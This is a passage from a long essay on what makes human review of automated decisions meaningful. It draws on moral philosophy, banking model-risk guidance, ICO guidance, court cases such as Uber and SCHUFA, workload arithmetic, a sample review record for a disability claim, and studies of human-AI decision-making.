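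The model counts all errors equally, although a wrongful refusal may cost the woman her rent while a wrongful award mostly costs the office money. An official who questions refusals more readily than awards might do some good even with a negative net gain. The model also assumes that changing a wrong outcome makes it right, but an official might replace an award that is too low with one that is too high. It leaves out the official's time, the appeals that would have corrected some errors anyway, and the value to a claimant of having someone consider her case.

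How well officials check for errors probably also depends on their power to correct them. Officials whose objections fail nine times out of ten have little reason to keep looking for errors, so they would soon spot fewer than 80% of them. If officials know that an objection will settle the claim, they may check the objection more carefully before raising it.

### Control and knowledge in moral philosophy

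The moral argument goes back at least to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in about 350 BC. Aristotle held that people deserve praise or blame for what they do voluntarily, and that compulsion and ignorance can each make an act involuntary. A man carried off by the wind is compelled, because he contributes nothing to where he lands. Someone who gives a man a drink to save him, and kills him with it, acts in ignorance of what the drink will do. An act is voluntary when it begins in the person who does it and that person knows the particular circumstances.

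For Aristotle, ignorance excuses only when it concerns the particular facts, such as what is in the cup, and not what one ought to do. An official who didn't know that the software had misread a date may have an excuse, but one who thought it was fine to refuse people without reading their letters does not. Ignorance that comes from carelessness is no excuse either. Aristotle points out that lawmakers punish people for not knowing laws they could easily have learned, and double the penalty for offenders who were drunk, because they had the power not to get drunk.

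Pressure is harder to classify than physical force. Sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm would never do so in good weather, but Aristotle counts the act as more voluntary than not because they choose it at the time. An official who approves a bad refusal for fear of a poor appraisal is more like these sailors than like a man carried off by the wind. Aristotle pardons people who give in to pressure that nobody could withstand. The fear of a poor appraisal is not that strong, but the threat of losing one's job is a more difficult case.

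Modern philosophers usually treat control and knowledge as separate conditions that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for moral responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility* describes one standard account, on which people have control if they could have done otherwise.

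The knowledge condition covers up to four things: what the person is doing, what makes it wrong, what will result and what else they could do. The official could be mistaken about any of them. They might think the click only saves a draft, overlook the evidence in the woman's favour, assume a colleague will check the letter before it goes out, or believe they have no power to award the benefit.

The tax officer in Hobart made the last of these mistakes. Perhaps because of cases like his, some philosophers consider knowledge part of control (*Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The office has to provide both knowledge and control, however philosophers classify them.

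Philosophers disagree more seriously about what a person can be expected to know. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button at a fitness centre, thinking it is a light switch. It starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. John had thrown away the centre's instruction booklet without reading it, and most people would blame him for that. But Zimmerman argued in 1997 that John is to blame for throwing it away only if he knew at the time that this was wrong. If he didn't, we have to look for an earlier failing he was aware of, and often there isn't one. On this view, very few careless people deserve blame.

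Critics reply that this excuses too many people. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and feeds the child the wrong food seems blameworthy, despite being unaware of the danger at the time. The critics seem right about the benefits office, at least where the doctor's letter was one click away and the official had time to read it. The office could avoid most of the dispute by having the letter and the list of known errors open beside the recommendation, because an official could then hardly claim ignorance.

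An experiment suggests that taking away people's control also affects how much they feel they know. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI system let participants select all six, four, two or only one of them. They could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

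Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than those with two or six. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation. Having six options rather than two made no significant difference, so people may need only one real alternative to feel responsible. The participants were not experts, no real drone crashed, and feeling responsible is different from being responsible. Still, an official who can only click "approve" may stop trying to understand the claim.

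### Four conditions for effective oversight

Authority and knowledge are not quite enough. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They list four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
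- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on any available course of action and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to do the job properly.

A reviewer has no causal power if the options for intervening are what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores interventions by default. Unattractive options still count, so an official who has to write a long report after every override has causal power but may not want to use it. Sterz and colleagues warn that such a duty can lead people to let wrong outputs stand.

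Officials who know the rules and can change the outcome still lack self-control if they are too exhausted to concentrate. Badly designed work can have a similar effect. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

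Intentions matter because power and knowledge can serve a bad purpose. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overturns its high rankings of people of colour. More authority or a better understanding of the system would make this person more dangerous. The formula for the 1,000 claims has no separate term for intentions, so an official who spots an error but ignores it to finish early would count as having little authority.

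Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions amount to moral responsibility, and summarise their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". On this view, the racist is fully responsible but ineffective. The equation works less well for an official who never opens the doctor's letter. Read literally, it implies that the official is not responsible for the refusal because they lack epistemic access, which seems too generous. The definition gives a better answer when applied to the earlier choice not to open the letter, since the official knew it was in the file and could have opened it.

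The definition is also vague about how much power or knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues say this is deliberate, because a factory robot and an admissions tool require different kinds of oversight. An office would still have to work out what its officials need to know about chronic fatigue.

The four conditions do help reveal gaps in a law. Sterz and colleagues compared them with Article 14 of the EU AI Act and found that it covers causal power, self-control and epistemic access, but has little about intentions. They also noticed that the Act's list includes understanding a system's output but not its input, which matters in cases like the misfiled letter.

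Gaube and colleagues turn these conditions into two activities, monitoring and intervention. Monitoring requires that the information is available and that the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. For the woman's claim, the original letter has to be in the file, and the official has to notice its date and understand what a relapse in September means under the benefit rules. If the system shows only its own timeline, monitoring fails at the first step, however much the official knows.

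To intervene, a person must be able to act, and the action must be feasible. Ability includes permission, skill, coordination with colleagues and willingness, which restates the condition of fitting intentions. Feasibility depends on effort and cost. An official may have permission to override a recommendation, but if doing so takes three hours, it isn't feasible on a busy day.

The ability to intervene also includes a correct understanding of the situation, so both activities require knowledge. This makes the framework less tidy but more realistic, because an official may know that a recommended award is too low without knowing the right amount.

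Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, while Sterz and colleagues define it by what the reviewer has, such as authority and knowledge. A reviewer can meet the second definition without meeting the first. In the invented example, even the knowledgeable official with full authority adds 19 errors, and would do more harm than good if the system made only 10. The 2026 framework accounts for this at its most demanding level, "synergy", where the human and the AI system together can outperform either alone. To reach that level, a reviewer has to leave correct outputs alone as well as catch wrong ones.

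### Effective challenge in banks

American bank regulators arrived at a similar list, apparently without drawing on philosophy. Banks use statistical models to decide on loans, value assets and work out how much capital they need. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It called for "effective challenge" of these models, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

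Effective challenge to a bank's models depended on incentives, competence and influence. Competence meant technical knowledge and modelling skill. Influence came from stature within the bank and support from senior management as well as explicit authority, so a junior analyst with a formal right to block a model might still lose an argument with the head of lending. Incentives were stronger when the challengers were separate from the developers, and when pay and the bank's culture supported challenge.

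The regulators doubted that a model's users would challenge it well, because users were less likely to question results that favoured them. A claims team under pressure to clear a backlog likewise has little reason to question a system that closes claims quickly.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 text, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge but describes the challengers differently. They need expertise, independence, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change".

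The definition is narrower because it now refers to independence instead of incentives. It no longer mentions pay or culture, although another passage warns of conflicts of interest between the groups that develop and validate models.

The new guidance is also less binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. It therefore covers a bank's statistical credit score but not a language model that drafts the letter refusing the loan. Effective challenge also applies to the model as a whole, so the people who carry it out are closer to monitors than to reviewers of single cases.

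Competence and influence correspond to knowledge and authority, and incentives partly serve the purpose of fitting intentions. The agreement between philosophers, oversight researchers and bank regulators is weaker evidence than it would be if their lists were fully independent. Sterz and colleagues drew on philosophical accounts of responsibility, and two of them, Langer and Baum, also worked on the 2026 framework, but the regulators relied on their experience of supervising banks. None of these works measures whether reviewers who meet the conditions catch more errors than those who don't.

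### Splitting the conditions between two people

The benefits office has a medical adviser who understands chronic fatigue but cannot decide claims, and an official who can decide them but may not understand the condition. Requiring one person to have both authority and knowledge seems too strict, because this pair could then never review a claim properly. Aristotle observed that people ask others to help them deliberate on important questions when they don't trust their own judgement, and he held that what people can do through their friends is, in a sense, within their own power.

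Suppose the adviser reads all 1,000 claims in the invented example and performs like the knowledgeable reviewer, raising 40 sound objections and 19 mistaken ones. If the official accepts every objection, the net gain is 21, the same as if the adviser had decided alone. If the official cannot judge the objections and accepts half of each kind, the net gain falls to about 10. But if the official understands enough to accept 36 of the sound objections and only 5 of the mistaken ones, the net gain rises to 31. A team can therefore do better than one good reviewer if the person with authority also has some knowledge.

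These figures are based on the adviser seeing every claim. Under the office's clause, however, officials must consult the adviser when they cannot judge the medical evidence, so they have to recognise when they can't. An official who doesn't know that chronic fatigue can worsen a day after exertion will probably see nothing to ask about. If officials refer only 10 of the 50 wrong recommendations, an adviser who spots 80% of errors will catch 8.

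Once a claim reaches the adviser, the official and the adviser each need information from the other. The official needs to send the original letters as well as the system's summary, and explain what the benefit rules ask, for instance whether the woman can walk a certain distance repeatedly. Before the decision letter goes out, the adviser needs to say which evidence contradicts the recommendation and how certain the contradiction is, in terms the official can follow. "The letter of 4 September describes three days in bed after one walk" is more useful than "clinically inconsistent" because the official can check it. Afterwards, the official should tell the adviser what happened to the claim so that the adviser can learn which objections were useful.

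The person with authority must also be willing to listen, as naviHealth's physicians reportedly were not. An office could make objections harder to ignore by letting its adviser put a claim on hold. The official would still decide, but could not send a refusal without first answering the adviser's objection in writing. This would give the adviser some of the influence that bank regulators expect a challenger to have.

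How responsibility works in a team is less clear. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility if each has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Their definition does not cover a group that meets these conditions only collectively, though they say it could be adapted. Dividing the task can often avoid the problem. The adviser controls the advice and knows the medicine, so can be responsible for whether the advice is sound. The official can be responsible for asking the right question and taking the answer seriously. But each must know which part is theirs, or each may assume the other has checked the dates.

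Under the ICO's draft guidance and California's privacy rules, the same person should have both the knowledge and the authority. An office that leaves all the understanding to an adviser therefore risks failing a legal test, even if the adviser and the person with authority work well together and rarely make a mistake.

The office should keep requiring its officials to know the field and the system, and use the adviser to add to that knowledge. It should also stop relying on officials to notice when they need help. Its clause could require that the adviser see every recommended refusal that involves a fluctuating condition, such as chronic fatigue, and a random sample of other claims. From the sample, the office would learn which kinds of claim its officials should have referred but didn't.

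## What makes the review of a single case count

An official who knows the benefit rules, understands the software and has full power to award the benefit can still refuse the woman's claim without opening her file, in which case those qualifications don't help her. For the review to count, the official has to look at her particular claim before the decision takes effect and read the evidence as well as the recommendation. This takes time, and the office has to be able to show afterwards that the official did this.

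The ICO's draft guidance covers timing, individual cases, evidence and records. It has no separate criterion for how long a reviewer must spend on a case, but no reviewer can take the relevant data into account in two seconds.

### Before the decision takes effect

In one ICO example, a bank's software decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO concludes that the decision lacks meaningful human involvement. However thorough the later check is, the bank has already applied an outcome that nobody considered.

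Timing is harder to judge when the software takes a provisional step. Suppose the woman already receives the benefit and the system flags her for possible fraud. It suspends her payments the same day, and an official reads the file a week later. The official can still decide whether she keeps the benefit but is too late to prevent the suspension, and her rent may have come due during that week. The ICO warns that an automatic freeze on a bank account can itself be a significant decision, and the same reasoning would apply to a suspended benefit. The office should either have an official review the suspension before it starts or keep paying her until someone has read the file.

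Human involvement can also come too early to count as a review of the case. The ICO accepts that a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to take has made that decision itself, even though software then applies the rule. A rule at the benefits office to refuse everyone who scores below 40 is different, because the system produces the score by evaluating the claimant's personal information, and no human has considered that evaluation.

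### Every case, including the low scores

Suppose officials check a random 40 of each week's 400 claims and let the software decide the rest. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, the officials will see about two of the 20 or so wrong ones. The ICO's draft test applies to each decision an organisation makes about a person, so the other 360 decisions are solely automated, however carefully the officials check the 40. The sample still helps whoever monitors the system estimate its error rate.

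An employer can fail this condition without planning any spot checks. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports on employers whose automated recruitment tools scored each candidate for "fit", based on written applications and skills tests. Most believed that the scores only supported their decisions, because hiring managers had to review them, usually on a dashboard, and select candidates by hand. But the employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

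In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open every candidate's answers. The manager was told in training to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicks to make each one.

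The same manager, using the same tool on the same day, can review one candidate properly and rubber-stamp the next. Whether an amber candidate got a review depends on whether the manager opened that application. The candidate cannot tell from a rejection email, and the employer may not know either unless the software logs which applications the manager opened.

This is also a poor way to divide a manager's attention. If the tool wrongly marks a weak candidate green, someone will probably notice at the interview. But nobody will meet a strong candidate it wrongly marks red, so the manager's review is the only chance to correct that mistake.

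The ICO contrasts this with an example of meaningful involvement, in which a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, can also consult their CVs, and then decides whether to progress or reject each one. Employers that cannot review every candidate this way may still automate the decisions, but they must apply the legal safeguards, such as letting candidates contest the outcome.

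Employers' own accounts of their checking are more reassuring than what the ICO saw. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight at all. The figures cover all kinds of AI, so many of these outputs were not decisions about people. They also depend on what each organisation calls a check, and the manager who glanced at the red candidates could honestly have reported checking. A survey by the background-checking company Zinc, also cited by the ICO, found that 37% of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals automated their rejections entirely.

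### What the Amsterdam court wanted to see

Courts have also questioned whether a claimed review happened. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that the drivers were from London and wanted to know how the companies' algorithms worked. The Ola drivers asked about a fraud probability score, an earnings profile and the allocation of rides, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The most relevant Uber case concerned four drivers whose accounts the company had permanently closed, accusing them of fraud.

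Uber said that humans had made those decisions. Its software looked for signs of fraud, such as a driver repeatedly cancelling rides within a short time. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, two employees on a risk team then had to agree before the company closed an account. Uber's protocols also required them to analyse facts beyond the software's output, according to a law firm's account of the case, BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. As described, this is a better review than most organisations offer. The court of first instance accepted that humans had reviewed the decisions, but the Court of Appeal overturned that finding, Fountain Court (2023) reports.

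For three of the drivers, the appeal judges found that Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome. They saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. The messages closing the accounts were very general and mentioned no concrete conduct (Biber, 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*). The court concluded that the human intervention was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", so the decisions were solely automated and breached Article 22 of the GDPR.

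The court reached the opposite conclusion in the fourth driver's case. He did not dispute that Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, so the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened. It is hard to interview a driver without looking at his case, and he may provide information that the software could not have had, though an interview does not prove that the interviewer had an open mind.

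Neither Biber nor BDK Advokati reports a finding that Uber's employees were unqualified. Biber mentions that the court took into account the risk team's location in Kraków, but not why it mattered. BDK Advokati comments that a reviewer must be authorised and competent to change the decision, which is the standard in the European guidelines. The ruling therefore offers little help on what a reviewer must know. It is much more useful on proof, because Uber lost when it could not show that anyone had followed its protocols in these drivers' cases, and the court did not have to find that the protocols themselves were bad.

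According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the deactivation dispute, there were also no examples or figures of cases in which the risk team spoke to a driver before making a final decision. The summary needs some caution because its closing statement, that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention, contradicts the other accounts.

The court held that the right to an explanation of an algorithm's logic covers only solely automated decisions. Because the fourth driver had been interviewed, the decision about him did not qualify, and the court rejected his request for information while granting the others'. Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a human finally makes. The driver still had a good reason to want to know why the software had flagged him.

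### When the score is already the decision

Uber's software and its reviewers belonged to the same company, but in the SCHUFA case one company calculated the score and another used it. SCHUFA is a private German agency that rates how likely people are to pay their debts. When a person with a negative score asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency explained only the basics, claiming commercial secrecy. A German court then asked the EU Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

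SCHUFA did not refuse anyone a loan, and a lender could have a human make the final decision. But Advocate General Pikamäe, who advised the court, argued in March 2023 that a score can predetermine the lender's answer, making the lender's own step a formality. The German court had reported that, in the experience of data protection authorities, the score played the decisive role in lending. As Biber explains, Pikamäe also worried that a narrow reading of Article 22 would leave people unable to effectively use their rights to obtain information and to correct or erase their data.

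The Court of Justice agreed in December 2023, holding that calculating the score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. A loan officer who sees a low score and refuses the loan may therefore have become involved too late, because the agency's software had already produced the decision that mattered.

The court did not say how strong the reliance must be. A lender might refuse almost everyone with a low score because its loan officers never look further, or because they look carefully and find that the scores are usually right. Telling these apart would require knowing what else the officers read and whether it could have changed the answer. The same would apply if the benefits office bought its scores from a supplier. The SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit, so it does not bind UK courts, but they may take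 it into account.

Later cases have concerned explanations more than the quality of human review. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the April ruling and owed €584,000 in penalty payments, according to Eurofound (2023), an EU agency that studies working conditions. In a February 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company, the Court of Justice held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated decision about them.

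A Dutch collective action from 2026 may test Article 22 further. The foundation WIE International claims that Uber breaches the article by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides automatically. No court has ruled on this claim. It differs from the claims about account closures because the foundation alleges that no human takes part at all. Two employees could in principle discuss whether to close an account, but they could hardly discuss every fare before the ride starts.

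### How many cases one person can review

Volume also limits what a hiring manager can do. If a manager needs three minutes to read each application, 400 applications take 20 hours. If the employer allows four hours, the manager has 36 seconds per application.

A manager in this position will probably spend more than 36 seconds on some candidates and less on others. If the tool marks 60 candidates green and the manager gives each of them the full three minutes, that takes three of the four hours and leaves less than 11 seconds for each of the other 340. This is close to what the manager in the ICO's example did, and more training would not have provided the 16 extra hours needed. The employer could give five managers four hours each, find a way to attract fewer applications, or admit that it is rejecting most people automatically and apply the safeguards. The benefits office has less choice,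 because the rules on health data restrict its use of solely automated decisions.

The American health insurer Cigna is accused of letting its doctors spend almost no time on each case. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors could reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents. A former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials in about ten seconds, as reported in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

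Doctors need 100 hours to issue 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each, and would need 20,000 hours at four minutes each. Cigna's internal dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for a decision on whether to approve treatment in advance, according to a later report on the website of PNHP, a group that campaigns for national health insurance in the US. Debby Day, who worked as a medical director at Cigna, recalled colleagues telling her that they could not do these cases well in four minutes.

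The Hospitalist reports that members of Cigna's health plans sued in California, alleging that the company used an algorithm called PxDx to avoid the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. Cigna says it uses technology to verify coding and created the system to speed up approvals for certain routine screenings. If a claim fails only because its billing code does not match the insurer's list, a doctor may not need the patient's file to see that. But then the doctor's click adds nothing to the software's check, and presenting the denial as a medical judgement would be misleading.

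Better evidence exists on how rising volume affects reviewers, although it comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

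By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. The typical change had also grown, from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that human reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%.

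The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, since good code does not need a comment. Still, reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of attention and to have met the extra demand mostly by approving more without comment.

The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or how easy the code is to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually well placed to use AI.

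The stable quality measures should not reassure a benefits office much. Bad code may make a product stop working, and a developer can undo the change, but an office's systems keep working when it wrongly refuses a disabled woman's claim, and she may not appeal. The office also cannot solve the problem by having a second AI system check the first, as the software company largely did. The second system might catch some errors, but a decision on a claim that only software had read would still be solely automated.

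An office that has calculated how many reviewers it needs should recalculate whenever its caseload rises. A minimum time on screen would prevent one-second approvals, but time alone cannot show that a review took place, because an official could leave a file open without reading it.

### A record that someone else can check

The ICO tells organisations to record how the human was involved in a decision, and Uber's defeat illustrates why. A ticked box marked "reviewed" would not have helped the company much. A reviewer who hasn't done the review would find it much harder to give a page reference to the key evidence than to tick a box.

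The software can log when the official opened the file and which documents they looked at. But the official should write the reasons before the decision letter goes out, because anyone who explains a decision weeks later will be tempted to defend it. If writing the reasons takes three minutes a claim, 400 claims a week will take 20 hours, which the office must include when it calculates staff time.

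The record below is for the woman's claim. The official has found that the system misread the date on her doctor's letter. Because chronic fatigue fluctuates and the system recommended refusing the claim, the medical adviser had to see it too. An official who agreed with the system would fill in the same fields.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | Disability benefit, claim 4471, chronic fatigue |
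| **System's recommendation** | Refuse. Claimant walked to the shops on 31 August; condition improving since April |
| **Reviewer** | R. Shah, benefits official, with power to award or refuse this benefit |
| **Qualifications** | Passed assessment in benefit law and medical evidence, May 2026; completed training on the current version of the system, July 2026 |
| **File open (software log)** | 22 September 2026, 10:02 to 10:39 |
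| **Evidence read** | Claim form; original letters from the claimant's doctor dated 15 June and 4 September 2026 |
| **Most important evidence** | Letter of 4 September. Page 1: in bed on Tuesday and Wednesday after walking to the shops on Monday. Page 2: cannot stand for ten minutes |
| **Known errors checked** | Dates. The system filed the letter of 4 September under 9 April. I have corrected the timeline |
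| **Medical adviser** | Dr K. Owen, 22 September, 14:10: "People with this condition often get worse a day or more after exertion. The two letters describe an improvement in June and a relapse in September." |
| **Decision** | Override the recommendation and award the benefit, 22 September, 14:32 |
| **Reasons** | The question is whether she can walk this distance repeatedly. One walk put her in bed for two days, so she cannot. The system treated her relapse as older than her improvement |
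| **Decision letter** | I read the letter, confirmed that it states the award correctly and released it at 14:40 |
| **Follow-up** | Reported the date error to the person who monitors the system |

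## Whether human review improves decisions, and how to test it

The official who handled claim 4471 read the file, found the misread date and awarded the benefit. But the office cannot judge from one good review whether its officials correct more mistakes than they make. Someone has to compare decisions made with review against decisions made without it.

### People and AI, together and apart

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people and an AI system did a task separately and together. The results are in standard deviations, so tasks scored in different ways can be compared. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

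The results behind that average depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One research team used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

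In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as a benefits official does. But many participants were students or online workers, and few tasks resembled a disability claim.

Those experiments also mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers, and found similar results. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers.

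AI agents did nearly all the work on the new analysis, including reading the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. The result deserves some trust mainly because it matches the earlier one, and the two analyses share almost no studies. The new analysis also links better results to having people and AI do different parts of a task. It can't show that this division caused the improvement, but an office could try it, for instance by having software put the letters in order and leaving the medical evidence to the official.

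### What happened in American courts

Bail hearings provide better evidence on real decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial of about 1,900 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether to release an arrested person on a signature or to demand cash. In roughly half the cases, chosen at random, the judge also saw an algorithm's recommendation, based largely on the person's age and criminal history.

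The algorithm's recommendations did not make the judges significantly more accurate. The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judges, mostly by requiring cash bail from more people who would have committed no crime if released on just a signature.

It is hard to count a judge's mistakes, because nobody can observe what a person required to pay cash would have done without that condition. The researchers got around this with some arithmetic:

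> Wrong decisions = people released on a signature who then offended + people asked for cash who would not have offended

Nobody can count the people in the last group, but their number equals everyone who would not have offended if released on a signature, minus those whom the judge did release that way and who did not offend. Chance decided which cases came with a recommendation, so the share of people who would not have offended should be about the same with and without one. That share cancels out when the researchers subtract one error rate from the other, so they can tell whether the recommendations changed the error rate without knowing the rate itself. The algorithm did not decide any cases in the trial, so the researchers could calculate only a range for the algorithm alone.

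*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) looked only at what happens when judges in a US city override an algorithm. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most chose no better than at random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. There is some evidence that the better judges used relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking events.

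Both findings can be true, because the algorithms and courts differed and the Dane County trial covered all of the judges' decisions, not just their overrides. A benefits office can't rely on either court's results, because it needs to know how well its own officials make decisions with its own system.

### Whether reviewers prevent discrimination

Lawmakers also expect reviewers to catch unfair recommendations. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 members of the public added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs of these people. Their pay depended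 on how well a person they had chosen did.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the professionals who used it that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

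The warning did not help much, because the professionals followed both systems about equally. They favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight may not prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, but it had no group in which the AI chose alone, so it cannot show how much the professional reviewers reduced the AI's bias. They may have reduced it a lot, because even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. They also lost much of the AI's accuracy, since most would have earned significantly more by always following it.

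Interviews with 13 of the participants about how they decide showed that they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends monitoring outcomes and giving decision-makers both this guidance and data on their own performance and possible biases.

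### Green's objection

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. They defer to wrong recommendations, override right ones, and trust a system more when its recommendations come with explanations, even if the recommendations are wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

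Green's second, more political argument is that if reviewers don't catch a system's mistakes, a rule requiring reviewers makes a flawed system look safe enough to use. His main example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *Loomis*, which let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that isn't allowed to change any.

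He also thinks better reviewers would not solve the whole problem. If a government should not use facial recognition on the public at all, a reviewer who corrects every false match only makes the practice easier to defend.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than simply removing human reviewers. An agency would have to justify a high-stakes algorithm in writing before using it. It would need to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, that this one is reliable, and that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The agency would test the last point in experiments, first with laypeople and then with the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city council approval for surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep checking how staff used the system.

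People who defend human review accept much of this. Gaube and colleagues agree that oversight fails easily and that bad design gives only an illusion of control. But they attribute these failures to the design, and they treat oversight as one of several layers of protection. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues that the law should require such tests, and gives examples where review worked, including child welfare experts in the UK who corrected an algorithm's bad advice. In a policy brief, Walter (2023) would use human overseers only in cases where someone has proved that they prevent harm.

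That is close to Green's position. The remaining dispute is over systems that nobody has tested with their reviewers. Green would keep them out of use, while most laws let an organisation use them once it has assigned a suitable reviewer.

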